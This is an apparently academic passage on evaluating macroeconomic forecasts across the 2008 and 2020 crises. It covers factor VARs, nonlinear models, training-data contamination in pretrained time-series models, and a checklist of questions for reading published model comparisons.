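A model that did well in one crisis may do badly in the next. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, forecast 20 quarterly US series from 2000 to 2024, using an expanding window that begins in 1960. Their models add three common factors $f_t$ to a VAR:

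$$y_t = \sum_{l=1}^{4} B_l\, y_{t-l} + B f_t + \text{error}, \qquad f_t = \gamma + \Psi(f_{t-1}-\gamma) + \text{error}.$$

The error variances change over time. In the dynamic version, each factor depends on its previous value through $\Psi$, which is set to zero in the static version. The benchmark is a VAR with stochastic volatility and no factors.

They report percentage gains over this benchmark, which are converted in the table to relative MSFEs for forecasts one quarter ahead. "Normal" covers all quarters except those in 2008–2009 and 2020–2021.

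| | Dynamic, normal | Dynamic, 2008–09 | Dynamic, 2020–21 | Static, normal | Static, 2008–09 | Static, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| Industrial production | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.88 | 0.93 |
| Durable goods orders | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| Consumer spending prices | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
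| Federal funds rate | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Series with a ratio below 1, out of 20 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 13 |

For nine series on output, spending and jobs, including GDP, payrolls and unemployment, the dynamic model was more accurate than the static one in normal times and in 2008–2009, but less accurate in 2020–2021. A forecaster who chose between them based on the financial crisis would have used the less accurate model for all nine series during the pandemic, although the difference was small for payrolls and unemployment.

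The shape of the two recessions probably explains the reversal. Output fell for several quarters in 2008 and 2009, so a factor that carried one quarter's weakness into the next improved forecasts. In 2020 a record rise immediately followed the record fall, so the same factor pushed forecasts the wrong way.

Hiraki and colleagues conclude that their factor models have clear advantages in both downturns. This holds for interest rates, but for GDP the dynamic model beat the benchmark only in normal times. Letting volatility affect the average forecast, the feature the paper is named for, makes little difference here. Even with it, the dynamic model's GDP ratio for 2020–2021 is 1.12, which is worse than the benchmark.

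Each crisis column covers eight quarters, and for GDP the fall and rebound of 2020 probably account for most of the squared error in the last column. The table is strong evidence that model rankings from one crisis do not necessarily hold in another, but it provides little evidence about which model would do better in a third crisis.

### Whether nonlinear models coped better with 2020

The failures of linear models in 2020 drew attention to methods that let the size of effects differ between calm and extreme conditions. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) concluded from UK data that nonlinear machine-learning methods were the most promising, but that some of them cannot extrapolate. A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current quarter resembles. A random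 forest averages many trees. Neither can forecast a value outside the range of outcomes in its estimation sample. A forest estimated on postwar US data to 2019 therefore could not have forecast the fall in GDP in 2020Q2, whatever the values of its predictors. Adding a linear component removes this limit.

Huber, Koop and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic Using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, built sums of regression trees into a VAR for four large euro area countries and got substantially better nowcasts than with a linear version. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović (2022), in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Recession and Recovery*, kept their existing US models and adjusted the forecasts by about the size of those models' errors during the financial crisis. This worked better than the other adjustments they tried, but it depends on the analogy between the two crises, as the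 choice of 1973–1980 did for inflation.

Nonlinear methods have done less well over longer periods. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compares them with linear models on 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019. The table shows one-month-ahead RMSFEs relative to a first-order autoregression.

| Model | Median series | Worst series |
|---|---|---|
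| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| Sum of regression trees with a linear part | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The trees did worse than the autoregression for the typical series, and the neural network made much larger errors than the autoregression on some persistent ones. Similarly, in Brini's volatility data, boosted trees and two neural networks fitted to each asset's own history had average one-day-ahead losses 5% to 17% higher than Log-HAR's.

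So the evidence for nonlinear models, like that for factor models, comes largely from crises. For 2020–2022, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar report that all their models became less accurate and struggled to beat the autoregression. They left out forecasts made from March to June 2020, but the econometric models still made some very large errors in the second half of that year. This exclusion would keep a three-month-ahead forecast made in January 2020 for April in the sample. In their figure captions, however, they say only that the months March to June are excluded, without specifying whether those are the months when forecasts were made or the months being forecast.

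### Pretrained models with 2020 in their training data

Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM, raise a different problem. Their developers train them once on a huge collection of series, and users then apply them to a new series without estimating anything. The versions in the main comparison by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar date from 2024, so their training data could include the pandemic.

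A pretrained model's parameters may already reflect what happened after March 2020, even if its input data stop there. Because of this pretraining contamination, its score for 2020 is not a record of what it could have forecast at the time. A conventional model avoids the problem because the researcher re-estimates it at each forecast date.

Training and test data can overlap directly. The listed training data for three of the model families in that study includes a public archive that contains a large part of FRED-MD, the database from which the 120 test series come. It is not always easy to establish what a model was trained on. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar list Lag-Llama, a small open model, as one of the three, while Brini finds no dataset labelled as finance or economics in the model's documentation.

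Retraining the large models on data only up to each forecast date would be very expensive, so Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar instead let the econometric models use later data too. They re-estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all data to December 2022 and scored them again over 1985–2019. Both then beat the autoregression on nearly every series and clearly beat the pretrained models, which they had roughly matched before.

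The experiment shows that hindsight can improve a model's accuracy by more than the usual gap between models. It probably overstates how much the pretrained models gained from hindsight, because the VAR was fitted to exactly the series it then forecast, while those series were a tiny part of the pretrained models' data.

Newer versions are more accurate. Over 1985–2019, Chronos-2 has a median RMSFE ratio of 0.945 one month ahead, compared with 0.965 for the factor model, and it also leads at the longer horizons. Its developers trained it largely on synthetic series, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that its training data directly overlap with the test data.

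Brini designed a test for contamination. If a model benefits from having market data in its training set, it should lose ground once the targets fall after that data ends. Few developers publish the end date, so he used the day on which the file of model parameters last changed, because no later data can have influenced it. He averaged each day's losses across the assets, subtracted the average loss of four econometric models estimated only on the previous 1,000 days, and regressed the result on a dummy for the period after that day, $t^*$:

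$$\bar L_t^{\text{model}} - \bar L_t^{\text{control}} = a + b\,\mathbb{1}\{t \ge t^*\} + u_t .$$

The control removes changes in how hard markets were to forecast, and a positive $b$ means the pretrained model's relative accuracy fell. Across nine models and three horizons, none of the 27 estimates was significant at the 5% level. With 1 January 2024 as the split for every model, versions of Chronos and Moirai did lose relative accuracy one day ahead. But Chronos's loss came mainly in 2024, before its file last changed, which does not fit contamination.

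The test has limited power. The file date may be much later than the end of the training data, so the "before" period may include targets that the model was not trained on. For TimesFM 2.5, only 83 trading days follow the file date. The test also does not isolate the pandemic itself, because an advantage confined to a few weeks of March 2020 would almost vanish in an average over years.

Brini adds that contamination should have helped many models, yet only TTM had a lower loss than Log-HAR at every horizon. With fewer than a million parameters, TTM has the least capacity to memorise data. He also notes that the known public training archives do not contain realised variance from five-minute returns. This argument is reasonable for volatility but does not apply to GDP, payrolls or consumer prices, which are among the most widely published series.

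Like the rebuilt New York Fed nowcast, a model released in 2024 can therefore supply only a reconstruction for 2020.

### Leaving 2020 out of a scoring rule

Live forecasting avoids contamination. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, four language models with web search spent six months producing hourly nowcasts of sixteen US indicators before each official release. The evaluation window excludes the pandemic, but the pandemic can still affect the scores.

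The study weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. Let $S_i$ be the surprise in a release, meaning its gap from the Bloomberg survey of economists divided by the usual size of such gaps. Let $r$ be the return on S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. The weight $\beta_i$ comes from a regression on a long historical sample:

$$r = \beta_i S_i + u, \qquad \hat\beta_i = \frac{\sum S_i\, r}{\sum S_i^2}.$$

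One pandemic release can dominate the estimated weight. Suppose 200 ordinary releases have surprises of about 1 and the true weight is 0.1. Adding one release with a surprise of 50 and a return of 1 lowers the estimate from about 0.1 to (20 + 50)/(200 + 2,500), or about 0.026.

A weight that is too small affects the ranking in a particular way. The score compares two sums of squared errors in predicting returns, one using the model's nowcasts and one using the economists' consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and so a return of zero:

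$$\text{score} = \frac{SS_{\text{consensus}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{consensus}} + SS_{\text{model}}} .$$

As $\beta_i$ approaches zero, so do the returns implied by the model's nowcasts, and every model's score moves towards zero, the consensus score. GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus overall, so it matters whether the weights are sound.

The robustness check re-estimates the weights $\beta_i$ without the COVID-19 window and rescores the same releases. The nowcasts, official figures and returns stay the same. The check therefore tests only the scoring rule, not how well language models would forecast during a crisis.

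### Questions to ask of a published comparison

A reader can check most published comparisons with the following questions.

1. **How many forecasts and how many separate episodes does each column contain?** Eight quarters of one crisis are closer to one observation than to eight.
2. **Do the dates refer to when the forecasts were made or to what they describe?** At long horizons, the two readings can put the collapse of 2020 in different columns.
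3. **Did the pandemic data enter the estimation samples, and did every model get the same treatment?** With a rolling window, the date on which 2020 drops out is a natural place to look for a change in the ranking.
4. **What was the benchmark's own error in each period?** A ratio can improve because the benchmark collapsed, as the euro area autoregression did in 2020Q3. Ratios alone, as in the inflation table above, cannot show this.
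5. **Does the ranking hold under a second loss?** If squared and absolute errors disagree, a few large misses are probably responsible, and a plot of the CSSFED will usually show when they occurred.
6. **Could the outcome have influenced the model?** For a pretrained model, this depends on when its training data end. For any other model, it depends on when its designers fixed the specification and whether the data are the vintages available at the time.
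7. **Would different cut-off dates change the result?** Two or three alternative dates are enough to show whether the authors' choice matters.
8. **Which test did the authors use in each period, and at what level?** An insignificant difference in a window that contains 2020 says little, and a model confidence set at the 50% level excludes models much more readily than one at 10%.
9. **Do the authors' conclusions match the columns?** A general claim about crises may describe interest rates and not GDP, or one horizon and not the others.
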